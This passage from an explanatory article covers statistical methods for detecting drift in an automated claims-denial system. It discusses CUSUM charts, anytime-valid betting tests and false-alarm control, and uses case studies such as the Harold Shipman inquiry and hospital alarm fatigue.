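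Salmon and colleagues mention starting the sum at half the threshold instead of zero. This could be useful after a repair because the next alarm comes sooner if the repair has failed, but it also makes an early false alarm more likely.

A smaller λ makes the moving average better at detecting small changes, while a larger λ suits big ones. The moving average can be slow to detect drift that begins after a run of low values. If it is at 38 when the drift begins, it takes about three days longer to reach the limit than if it starts at 40. The CUSUM can't build up a deficit like this because it never goes below zero.

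Each of these charts detects only a rise in denials. To detect a fall, the office would run a second CUSUM that adds up 37.5 − xₜ, and that chart would produce false alarms of its own.

#### Tuning for the wrong size of change

Suppose the office had tuned its CUSUM to a rise from 8% to 12%, with a reference value of 49 and a threshold of 11. The table compares the average number of days to an alarm.

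| Denial rate | p-chart | CUSUM tuned to 9% | CUSUM tuned to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (no change) | 520 | 530 | 600 |
| 8.5% | 140 | 40 | 120 |
| 9% | 49 | 13 | 33 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 12% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

At a denial rate of 9%, the CUSUM tuned to 12% takes 20 days longer to raise an alarm than the other CUSUM, and the office issues about 100 extra denials in those 20 days. An average day has 45 denials, which is below the reference value of 49, so the sum keeps falling back to zero and only a chance cluster of high days can set off the alarm.

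The opposite mistake, tuning for too small a change, does less harm. If the rate jumps to 12%, the CUSUM tuned to 9% is less than a day slower, which means about 16 extra denials. An office that doesn't know what size of change to expect should therefore usually tune its CUSUM to the smallest change it cares about. It could also run the p-chart to catch large jumps, with slightly higher limits on both charts to keep the number of false alarms the same.

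### Scoring each decision by likelihood

The halfway rule for the reference value comes from a more general method, which gives every decision a score. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the outcome after the change divided by its usual probability. For a rise in denials from 8% to 9%:

- A denial scores ln(0.09 / 0.08) = +0.1178.
- Any other outcome scores ln(0.91 / 0.92) = −0.0109.

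On a day with 500 claims and x denials, the scores add up to 0.1287 × (x − 42.46). Apart from the factor 0.1287, this is the same as subtracting a reference value of about 42.5 from the number of denials.

If each decision has its own score, the office can update the chart after every decision instead of waiting until the end of the day. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart of this kind, updated after every birth, that tracked newborns with low Apgar scores, a measure of a baby's condition. The usual rate was 0.44%. One year had 27 cases, ten more than expected, and the chart crossed its threshold. The article advises starting any investigation by checking the data.

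The scores can also allow for differences between cases. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM by Steiner and colleagues in which each patient has an expected probability of death, p. If R is the factor by which the odds of death would rise (the odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival), the score is

- ln(R / (1 − p + R × p)) if the patient dies
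- ln(1 / (1 − p + R × p)) if the patient survives.

With R = 2, denying a home-care claim for a few hours of help (usual denial rate 4%) scores +0.65, and denying one for round-the-clock care (24%) scores +0.48. Approvals score −0.04 and −0.22 respectively. If round-the-clock claims became more common, the overall home-care denial rate would rise, but the average score for each kind of claim would still be below zero. The sum would keep falling back to zero, so the change in case mix would not cause a string of false alarms.

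This protection depends on how accurate the expected probabilities are. If the model that produces them leaves out an important feature of the claims, a change in that feature can still look like a change in the system.

### Several outcomes at once

The same method works with more than two outcomes. The R package "surveillance", free software for monitoring public-health data, has a function for it called the categorical CUSUM. If f₀ is the usual probability of a day's counts and f₁ is their probability after the change, the statistic on day t is

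Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ln(f₁ / f₀)).

Suppose home care decisions are usually 82% approved, 10% referred and 8% denied, and the office wants to detect a change to 78%, 10% and 12%. Each approval scores ln(0.78 / 0.82) = −0.050, each referral scores 0 and each denial scores ln(0.12 / 0.08) = +0.405. A usual day, with 410 approvals, 50 referrals and 40 denials, totals −4.3. A day with 390 approvals, 50 referrals and 60 denials totals +4.8.

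The office has to specify in advance which change it is looking for. Suppose it had expected approvals to turn into referrals, with 78% approvals, 14% referrals and 8% denials. Each referral would then score +0.336 and each denial 0, and the day with 60 denials would add up to −2.7. The sum would stay near zero while the system denied 50% more claims than usual. A chi-square test could detect either change, but it would need more evidence to detect any particular one. The office could instead run a separate CUSUM for each change it is worried about.

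#### Rotavirus in Brandenburg

Salmon and colleagues demonstrate the method with monthly cases of rotavirus, a stomach infection, in the German state of Brandenburg. Two vaccines for infants became available in 2006, and Brandenburg recommended routine vaccination in 2009. If the vaccines worked, a larger share of the remaining cases should be in older people.

The researchers divided the cases into five age groups. They used data from 2002 to 2008 to model each group's usual share of cases, including a long-term trend and a yearly cycle. From 2009 they looked for a sevenfold rise in the odds of each older group relative to children under five. With a threshold of 2, the first alarm came in July 2009. In 10,000 simulations without a change, the probability of a false alarm within 60 months was 0.02.

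The real probability may be higher, because the age shares varied more than the model allowed, though a version that allowed more variation gave a similar chart. The change in this example was also easy to detect, since a sevenfold change in the odds is far larger than the rise in home-care denials. It came mainly from fewer cases in young children, with a small increase in people aged 70 and over. The researchers note that the shares should be interpreted only alongside the number of cases.

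Salmon and colleagues' second example shows how the cases that get counted can affect an alarm. They monitored the share of people with salmonella who were in hospital, using 2004 to 2012 as the baseline, and one alarm came in the third week of 2014. The share usually rises around the new year because the number of cases outside hospital falls while the number in hospital stays the same. They suggest that people with mild infections don't see a doctor when they are off work because they don't need a sick note. The dates of the holidays may have made this effect stronger than usual that year.

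### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM eventually gives a false alarm even if nothing changes. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that the same is true of an ordinary significance test repeated every day. Anytime-valid tests instead limit the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet. The office starts with a score of 1 and bets that the home-care denial rate is 12%. Each denial multiplies the score by 0.12 / 0.08 = 1.5, and every other outcome multiplies it by 0.88 / 0.92 = 0.957. If the true rate is still 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1.

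An alarm sounds if the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. With α = 0.01, the score has to reach 100. The probability that it ever does so by chance is at most 1%. To see why, suppose it were 2%. Someone who stopped betting as soon as the score reached 100 would end with an expected score of at least 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is impossible in a fair game that starts at 1. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

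The office can check the results after every claim and change its bet at any time, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the next outcome.

#### Why detecting a change needs restarts

A single bet works well if the drift is there from the start. Suppose the office bets on a rise to 9%, and the true rate is 9%. The logarithm of the score then grows by about 0.33 a day and reaches ln(100) = 4.6 after about 14 days.

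If the rate stays at 8%, however, the logarithm falls by about 0.32 a day, even though a few very lucky runs keep the expected score at 1. After 100 ordinary days, the logarithm is around −32. If the drift begins then, the score first has to make up this loss, and the alarm comes about 110 days later.

The office can avoid this by starting a new bet every day. The bet that starts on day τ gets a stake of 1 / (τ × (τ + 1)), so the stakes are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The alarm sounds when the combined score reaches 100, and the probability of a false alarm is still at most 1%. Later bets have smaller stakes, so they have to grow more. If drift begins after 100 ordinary days, the bet that starts with it has to multiply by about a million, which takes 42 days.

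| Method | Delay if drift is there from the start | After 100 ordinary days | After 1,000 ordinary days | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bet | 14 days | 110 days | 980 days | At most a 1% chance, ever |
| New bet every day | 16 days | 42 days | 56 days | At most a 1% chance, ever |
| CUSUM | 13 days | 13 days or less | 13 days or less | One in about 530 days |

Multiplying the CUSUM's sum by 0.1287 gives nearly the logarithm of a betting score that resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The threshold of 33 corresponds to a score of about 70. The resets help the CUSUM detect drift sooner, but the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

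The CUSUM is probably the better choice for the claims office, because one false alarm in a year and a half does much less harm than a month of extra denials. The permanent limit is more useful where an alarm automatically stops the system.

### Two recent monitors that use betting scores

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use betting to check whether a model's error rate has risen above a tolerated level, ε. After each decision, they multiply the score by

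1 + λ × (z − ε),

where z is the loss (1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, in the simplest case) and λ is the size of the bet, which is unrelated to the λ of the moving average. They choose λ from past losses and set it to zero while the average loss is below ε, so the score doesn't shrink during good periods. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. The guarantee holds for any kind of change in the data, provided the expected loss at each step stays at or below ε.

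The researchers set both ε and δ to 0.1 and ran 50 trials of each experiment. In one, a model had to separate ordinary photographs from pictures of house numbers, whose share rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. In another, a model trained on 11 years of satellite images had to classify land use in the next five years. They also used records of a ship's turbine as it wore out. The betting score kept false alarms within the limit and had the shortest delays of any method that guarantees this. Tracking the average error alone was faster but gave too many false alarms.

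The delay can be longer if the change comes late, because earlier good results make an alarm less likely. Using only recent losses shortens the delay but increases the risk of a false alarm. The researchers also monitored many possible cut-off scores for each model at once, but their guarantee covers each cut-off separately, not all of them together.

#### PITMonitor

Farran's method, PITMonitor, checks whether the relation between a model's predictions and the outcomes has changed. The model has to give probabilities for a range of possible values. For each case, PITMonitor calculates the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a model predicted a 90% chance that a patient would need 30 hours of care or less, and the patient needed exactly 30, the PIT is 0.9.

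PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method bets on the ranks that have been most common so far and starts a new bet at every observation, giving successive bets shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. With α at 0.05, the alarm sounded when the score reached 20. The changes were abrupt, gradual or local. Local changes affected a small part of the data at first and then spread. The table compares PITMonitor with three of the seven other detectors. Its last two columns give figures for the abrupt, gradual and local changes, in that order.

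| Detector | False alarms before the change | Changes detected | Average delay in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% / 99.1% / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% / 94.0% / 52.5% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% / 0.4% / 0.4% | 1 / 6 / 70 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where it had not already given a false alarm, since its false alarms and detections add up to 100%. ADWIN, which compares older and newer parts of a window whose length it adjusts, did too. ADWIN was faster and gave fewer false alarms, but its guarantee applies to one window at a time. Its false-alarm rate could be higher over a much longer stream, which the experiment did not test.

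The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate of 99.6%. That rate reflects the settings, because Farran ran it and the other detectors with the software's default values, and a threshold that suits one kind of data can be useless for another.

PITMonitor may miss a change that comes after a long stable period. As observations from after the change become part of the ranking, new ranks may look ordinary again before the score reaches the alarm threshold. An improvement in the model's predictions can also set off an alarm.

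#### The need for right answers

The two methods would respond differently to a system that was wrong from the start. PITMonitor would raise no alarm if the error stayed steady, because it detects only changes. The method by Timans and colleagues would raise one if the error rate was above the tolerated level, as it was for Michigan's fraud findings.

Both need the right answer for each case, but the claims office learns it for few cases, and often late. A monitor that relies on those answers would have a delay that no statistical method can remove.

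But the formula from Timans and colleagues works for any quantity between 0 and 1. The office could set z to 1 for a denial and ε to 8%. With λ = 0.54, this is the same as the bet on a denial rate of 12%. The office can use it without knowing the right answers, but it can show only that the denial rate has risen.

### The case of Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was a British family doctor who murdered patients for more than two decades, usually with injections of diamorphine. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Most were older women, whose deaths did not seem unusual individually.

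In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues asked whether a running count of deaths could have revealed Shipman's murders. They used yearly deaths from 1979 to 1997 among his patients aged 65 and over. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up the same likelihood scores as a CUSUM. It continues until the total reaches an upper boundary, which favours a change, or a lower boundary, which favours no change, according to lecture notes from the University of Oxford. The risk adjustment compares the deaths with the number expected, instead of using one fixed rate for every doctor.

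The test could have crossed its threshold in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on which other doctors were used to calculate the expected number. Police arrested Shipman in 1998, so the warning could have come 13 years before his arrest or only about a year before. In the same study, the test raised an alarm for children's heart surgery in Bristol, where it could have done so after a register was published in 1991, but not for a team of heart surgeons in London.

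In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) write that the earlier alarm would have come at the end of 1985, just before Shipman killed the 65th of his 260 known or probable victims. They stress that he was detectable only in theory, because nobody had death figures for each family doctor.

Adding up several years mattered because the yearly excess of deaths was small for a long time. In the early 1990s, Shipman's patients had about ten more deaths a year than expected, or 1.7 standard deviations, according to Plus Magazine's *could maths have caught shipman*. A yearly limit of three standard deviations would usually have missed this. Over four such years, the excess would grow to about 40 deaths while the standard deviation of the total only doubled, so the excess would be 3.4 standard deviations. By 1998 the yearly excess was nearly 40 deaths, and a single year would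 have been enough to cross the limit.

#### Innocent doctors who would also have set off the alarm

Spiegelhalter and Best warn that nobody knew how many innocent doctors would have crossed the same threshold. England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors. Some would have had high death rates because they specialised in caring for dying patients at home, and others by chance. The usual thresholds balance missed problems against false alarms for a single doctor, so an organisation that monitors thousands has to set them differently.

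The inquiry commissioned Imperial College London to test such a system on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Yearly death rates differed more than 30-fold between doctors, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' ages. They therefore allowed for overdispersion from differences they couldn't measure, and set the thresholds to account for the number of doctors. Twelve doctors crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates.

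At the same rate, about 320 of 27,000 doctors would have crossed the threshold in seven years. *Following Shipman*, the trial's report in *The Lancet*, gives a higher figure, 33 of 1,009 doctors, for a threshold designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations. That would be nearly 900 doctors nationally. The report gives a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Chance can still cause false alerts when organisations monitor fewer, larger units. English hospitals receive letters when a CUSUM suggests unusually high death rates, and *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that about one in five of these alerts could come from random variation alone.

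Spiegelhalter and Best still thought it feasible to monitor medical practices with risk-adjusted CUSUMs, given good data. They recommended using the charts to decide where to look first, then investigating cautiously in stages. Many alarms would probably come from data errors or differences between patients, and suspecting murder from the start would have been wrong for eleven of the twelve doctors in the trial.

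## Setting the thresholds

In the trial for the Shipman inquiry, a higher threshold would have spared some innocent doctors an investigation but delayed the alarm about Shipman. The claims office faces the same trade-off, and it can choose a threshold by estimating how much harm false alarms and delays would do.

### Weighing false alarms against delay

A false alarm costs the time that staff spend investigating it, and each day of undetected drift affects more claimants. The yearly cost of running a chart is roughly the sum of two amounts:

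- False alarms: false alarms a year × cost of an investigation
- Delay: drifts a year × days of delay × extra denials a day × cost of an extra denial

The home-care CUSUM is tuned to detect a rise in the denial rate from 8% to 9%, or five extra denials a day. Suppose the office expects one such rise every two years, an investigation costs $2,000 in staff time, and the office values the harm of an extra denial at $200.

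| CUSUM threshold | Days between false alarms | Average delay | Extra denials per drift | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 130 | 9 days | 45 | $5,600 | $4,500 | $10,100 |
| 28 | 270 | 11 days | 55 | $2,700 | $5,500 | $8,200 |
| 33 | 530 | 13 days | 65 | $1,400 | $6,500 | $7,900 |
| 38 | 1,040 | 15 days | 75 | $700 | $7,500 | $8,200 |
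| 43 | 2,020 | 17 days | 85 | $400 | $8,500 | $8,900 |

A threshold of 33 is the cheapest, but 28 and 38 cost only about 4% more, so rough estimates are good enough. A large error in the estimates can still change which threshold is cheapest. If an extra denial does $1,000 of harm, the cheapest threshold in the table is 23, which gives a false alarm about every four months.

Many people would object to putting a price on a frail person going without care, so the office can instead compare how many false alarms a lower threshold adds with how many extra denials it prevents. Each year, lowering the threshold from 33 to 28 causes about 0.66 more false alarms and prevents about 5 extra denials. Managers can then decide whether preventing seven or eight extra denials justifies one more investigation.

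A lower threshold is more practical when staff can quickly check each alert before investigating it fully. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's healthcare regulator handled alerts about high death rates. Staff first looked for recording errors and differences between patients, and contacted the hospital only if these didn't seem to explain the alert. They pursued 42 of the 85 alerts from August 2007 to July 2008.

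### Many categories at once

Suppose the office monitors 200 categories, some broad, like home care, and some narrow, like equipment claims from one district. If it tests each category daily with a false-alarm probability of 0.001, it should expect 200 × 365 × 0.001 = 73 false alarms a year, or about six a month. If there are four real drifts a year, only about one alarm in 20 will be real. (Overlap between the categories makes false alarms come in clusters but doesn't change their average number.)

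The office can set its thresholds according to the number of alarms its staff can investigate. If they have time for one false alarm a month, the 73,000 tests a year can produce 12 false alarms, so each test can have a false-alarm probability of 12 / 73,000 = 0.00016. For home care, this raises the daily limit from 61 denials to 64. If the denial rate then rises to 12%, the average delay before an alarm is about three days instead of two. An office that finds this too slow has to hire more investigators or monitor fewer categories.

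Another way to match the number of alarms to the staff available is to rank the categories and investigate the most unusual ones. England's health regulator used this method to choose which NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals and other health services) to inspect. It inspected the 10% with the most signs of undeclared problems, plus a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors found that trusts had wrongly claimed to meet 26% of the standards checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group. Inspections of the high-risk group therefore found false claims at twice the rate, but the random inspections showed that many problems lay below the cut-off. Ranking keeps the workload steady, but its weakness is that staff investigate the same number of categories however many have drifted.

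#### Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable probability of at least one false alarm by the number of tests. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related.

To keep the daily probability of any false alarm across all 200 categories to 0.001, the office would test each category at 0.001 / 200 = 0.000005. The home-care limit would then be 70 denials. If the denial rate rose to 12%, home-care denials would reach that limit on only about one day in ten, so detection would take 10 days on average, and about 200 extra people would be denied in that time. The correction would prevent almost every false alarm but slow detection, which seems the wrong choice if an alarm only prompts someone to look at the data.

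#### Controlling the false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. Ignoring it can result in many false alarms. The American company HealthGrades gave a hospital one star if its results were significantly worse than expected, using limits that 5% of average hospitals would fall below by chance. Between 10% and 15% of hospitals got one star. From this, Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculate that between a third and a half of the one-star hospitals were probably false positives.

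In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual method for controlling the false discovery rate. The office sorts the day's p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with q/m, the next with 2q/m, and so on, where q is the acceptable rate and m is the number of tests. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit and raises an alarm for that category and every category before it in the list.

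With q = 0.1 and 200 tests, the limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0013 and 0.0040, the office raises three alarms. With a Bonferroni correction and the same total of 0.1, the office would test every category at 0.0005 and raise only one alarm.

When no category has drifted, every alarm is false, so a method that keeps the false discovery rate at 10% would still give the office false alarms on 10% of days, or about 36 days a year. The limit for one category also depends on what happens in the others, so the same count of home-care denials could cause an alarm one day and not the next.

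The English regulator ran into this second problem. It had CUSUMs for about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 trusts, or nearly 200,000 charts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found it hard to justify thresholds that changed with the data to a general audience. In their experience, keeping false positives below 10% usually led to a p-value limit near 0.001, so they fixed the limit at 0.001. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. That is fewer than 200,000 separate tests at 0.001 would produce by chance, presumably in part because the regulator merged groups with few patients.

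For the claims office, a fixed limit based on staff time is probably better on ordinary days. Controlling the false discovery rate would be more useful just after a model update, when many categories may have changed at once.

#### One statistic for all the categories

The office could also combine all the categories into a single test. In *Simultaneous Monitoring of a Large Number of Heterogeneous Categorical Data Streams*, Bai and Li (2021) keep a moving average of the outcomes in each stream, measure its distance from the usual mix and convert that distance to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, these numbers are spread evenly across that range. The test raises an alarm when too many are close to 1.

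In a simulation of 1,000 streams, every sample contained 100 observations from each stream, and the thresholds were set to give one false alarm in 370 samples on average. In one experiment, the probability of one outcome rose from 50% to 52% in some of the streams that had started with two equally likely outcomes. The table gives the average number of samples until an alarm.

| Streams that changed | Combined statistic | Largest single deviation | Sum of deviations |
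|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 300 | 329 |
| 10 | 74 | 102 | 173 |
| 100 | 11 | 28 | 14 |
| 400 | 5 | 16 | 5 |

The combined statistic was the fastest or nearly the fastest in every row. But when only one stream changed, it took 291 samples, not much sooner than a false alarm would come, at 370. It's best suited to a fault that shifts many categories slightly. It also doesn't identify which categories changed, a problem Bai and Li describe as open. Their calculations assume independent streams, and categories that share a decision-maker may not be independent.

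### When the usual rate varies

All these probabilities assume that an unchanged system has a fixed denial rate. If an organisation makes 100,000 decisions a day, ten times as many as the claims office, and usually denies 8% of them, the standard deviation of its daily denial rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100,000), or 0.086 percentage points. The three-sigma limits are therefore about 0.26 points either side of 8%.

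Suppose the true rate normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, perhaps because different providers send their claims on different days. The total standard deviation is then √(0.086² + 0.5²) = 0.507 points. The limits are only about half a standard deviation from the average, so the measured rate falls outside them on about 61% of normal days.

| Decisions a day | Three-sigma limits | Normal days outside the limits, fixed rate | Normal days outside, rate varies by 0.5 points |
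|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ± 3.6 points | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.81 points | 0.3% | 15% |
| 100,000 | ± 0.26 points | 0.3% | 61% |

The same variation hardly affects the daily chart for home care, with its 500 claims, but makes the chart for all claims nearly useless. Overdispersion matters most in large categories because chance variation shrinks as the number of decisions grows, but variation in the underlying rate does not.

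#### Removing known causes first

*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends adjusting the limits for overdispersion only as a last resort, after looking for causes that the model has left out. In home care, for example, the system denies a smaller share of claims at weekends, which gives the underlying rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 points over the week. An office that widened its limits to allow for this variation would set the alarm at 70 denials instead of 59. Separate limits for weekdays and weekends would set it lower than 70, at 65 denials on a weekday and 43 on a weekend day.

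Some variation will remain after the office has dealt with the causes it knows about. Widening the limits to allow for it is a statistical correction, but it is also a judgment that this much variation in the decisions is acceptable.

#### Laney's adjusted chart

The p′-chart, which David Laney proposed as a correction to the ordinary chart for proportions, multiplies the width of the limits by a factor estimated from the data. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the calculation:

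1. For each day, subtract the usual rate from the observed rate and divide by the standard deviation that the ordinary formula gives. The result is the day's z-score.
2. Find the difference between each z-score and the previous one, ignoring the sign, and average these differences.
3. Divide the average by 1.128 to get σz, and set the limits at p ± 3 × σz × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

1.128 is the average absolute difference between two independent values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. So if the ordinary formula is right, σz is close to 1 and the limits stay about where they were.

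Suppose the claims office denies 812, 765, 851, 790, 733 and 806 claims on six successive days. With an average of 800 and a standard deviation of 27.1, the z-scores are 0.44, −1.29, 1.88, −0.37, −2.47 and 0.22. Consecutive z-scores differ by 2.39 on average, so σz is 2.12, which raises the upper limit from 881 denials to 972.

Six days are enough to show the arithmetic but not to set a limit. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) warn in *The I′-chart* that limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. Their chart also estimates variation from successive differences, and its limits matched Laney's for proportions. It works for averages too, and its limits widen when there are few cases. At a clinic for children with diabetes, the average blood-sugar reading for April 2020 looked unusual until the chart accounted for how few patients the clinic saw that month.

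It is not unusual for limits to double in width when they are corrected for excess variance. In national audit data from 41 hospitals, *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* found 4.39 times the expected variance, which makes the limits 2.1 times as wide. Several hospitals were outliers before the correction. Two remained afterwards, one worse than expected and one better.

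#### A model with varying shares

The Dirichlet-multinomial model describes overdispersion in several outcomes at once. Each day it draws a new set of outcome shares at random around the usual mix, then draws the day's decisions using those shares. The variance of the number of denials is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the shares vary. For a denial rate of 8% that varies by 0.5 points, ρ is 0.005² / 0.0736 = 0.00034. The last factor in the formula is then 1.17 for 500 decisions, 4.4 for 10,000 and 35 for 100,000. One value of ρ therefore covers categories of very different sizes, whereas Laney's factor has to be estimated separately for each.

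The choice of adjustment can affect which cases stand out. Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared two adjustments for hospital death rates in 2006. One multiplied the chance variation by a constant, and the other added a fixed amount of variation between hospitals. Mid Staffordshire, where an investigation later found sustained excess deaths, was outside the upper limit only with the second adjustment.

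Salmon and colleagues' software for public-health data supports the Dirichlet-multinomial model, which can supply the probabilities for a CUSUM with several outcomes. But the model uses one value of ρ for all the outcomes. When ρ is 0.00034, the approval rate for home care varies by 0.71 points and the referral rate by 0.55 points. If the referral rate varies much more than that, perhaps because staff are sometimes too busy to take referrals, the CUSUM will give too many false alarms for them.

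#### Limits from past data

The office can avoid choosing a model by setting the limit at a level that past days rarely exceeded, but this requires a long record. Only three or four days in a year fall in the top 1%, so a year of data is far too little to find the level that an unchanged system exceeds once in 1,000 days.

A compromise is to fit a simple model to comparable past periods. Salmon and colleagues describe a method that European public-health institutes use for infection counts. It fits a trend to counts from the same weeks in earlier years and estimates how many times larger the variance is than chance alone would produce. Five years of records, with three weeks on either side of the current week, give 35 values. A later version uses all the weeks and estimates the seasonal pattern.

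Past incidents can distort these limits. In 2011 contaminated sprouts caused a salmonella outbreak in Germany. When Salmon and colleagues applied a method that sets its limit from the previous seven weeks, the limit right after the outbreak was so high that the method would have missed a smaller one.

#### When one day resembles the next

Laney's chart estimates variation from the differences between consecutive days, so it underestimates variation that persists from one day to the next. If the correlation between successive z-scores is 0.5, the average difference is √(1 − 0.5) = 0.71 times what it would be with no correlation. The nominal three-sigma limits are then at 2.1 standard deviations, and about 3.4% of normal days breach them, or one in 30 instead of one in 370.

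Correlation between days has an even larger effect on charts that combine many days. Over 14 days, chance variation in the average home-care denial rate has a standard deviation of 0.32 points. If the underlying rate also varies by 0.5 points and takes a new value each day, the total standard deviation is 0.35 points. If each value lasts for weeks, the total is about 0.60 points. A rise from 8% to 9% would be 2.8 standard deviations in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

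One remedy is to forecast each day's rate from the preceding days and monitor the forecast errors. But the forecast gradually adapts to a real drift, as a moving baseline does. It may be safer to keep the original chart and set its threshold by running it on past data, which already contain the correlation.

### The "Cry Wolf" experiment

Singh measured false alarms from five detectors on data with no drift. The data were about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a batch of records at random from the same data that served as the baseline, so every alarm was false. The batches ranged from 50 to 500 records, and Singh ran each test five times.

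The population stability index (PSI), from credit scoring, used ten groups and a fixed threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a feature. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a model to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the model succeeds too often. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30.

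| Records a day | PSI | KS | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The distribution of PSI explains the 30 alarms in the first row. With ten groups, 50 records a day and a large baseline, PSI is approximately a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom, divided by 50. It exceeds 0.2 when the chi-square variable exceeds 10, which happens about 35% of the time. With 14 independent features, the probability that none raises an alarm on a given day is 0.65¹⁴, or about 0.2%. By the same formula, limiting false alarms to 5% of days would require a threshold of about 0.49.

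The formula is less accurate for larger batches. It predicts alarms on about 7 days for batches of 100 records and on fewer than one day for batches of 150, while Singh observed 29 and 12.2. Rare values are a likely reason, because when a group that should have only one or two records a day has none, PSI can jump by far more than the approximation allows.

#### Problems with the other results

According to the paper's text, a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms from KS, MMD and LSDD, but in its tables the number of false alarms is the same with and without the correction at every batch size. The corrected limit is also wrong. It is given as 0.007, but 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036.

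The uncorrected KS results are surprisingly low too. Fourteen independent tests at 0.05 should cause an alarm on about 15 days out of 30, but most rows show 0.2. Perhaps the "standard" version already included a correction. MMD and LSDD need no correction for the number of features, because each makes only one comparison a day. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed PSI threshold fails in small batches, but it can't show what the Bonferroni correction achieves.

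A detector can also have few false alarms because it rarely raises any. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in batches of 200 records by up to 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift and PSI on 84%, but MMD never raised one.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Engineers often warn that staff will start to ignore a monitor that gives too many false alarms, but the evidence from hospitals is mixed. Hospitals have measured this "alarm fatigue" among nurses, whose bedside monitors sound far more often than any chart at the claims office would. In 2015, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues noted in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that people regarded alarm fatigue as a major threat to patients, although few data showed that it existed in hospitals.

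Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a later study at a children's hospital, in which only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. The typical response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached patients with a potentially lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes. They took 5.5 minutes if a patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention and 10.7 minutes otherwise. The number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time.

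The nurses seem to have judged which alarms were likely to matter. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports average response times of about seven minutes for all alarms but under one minute for those that required action. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers' suggestion that long-term exposure to unnecessary alarms may matter more than recent exposure. Tiredness may also have slowed the nurses, since response times rose 15% with each hour of a shift.

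*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them. An extra 4.8 alarms an hour added one second to the time taken to confirm a low-severity alarm, while it took an extra 128 an hour to add one second for a high-severity alarm. Two of the departments averaged an alarm every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. If the relationship holds over that range, those alarms add about 25 seconds to the time taken to confirm a low-severity alarm and about one second for a high-severity one.

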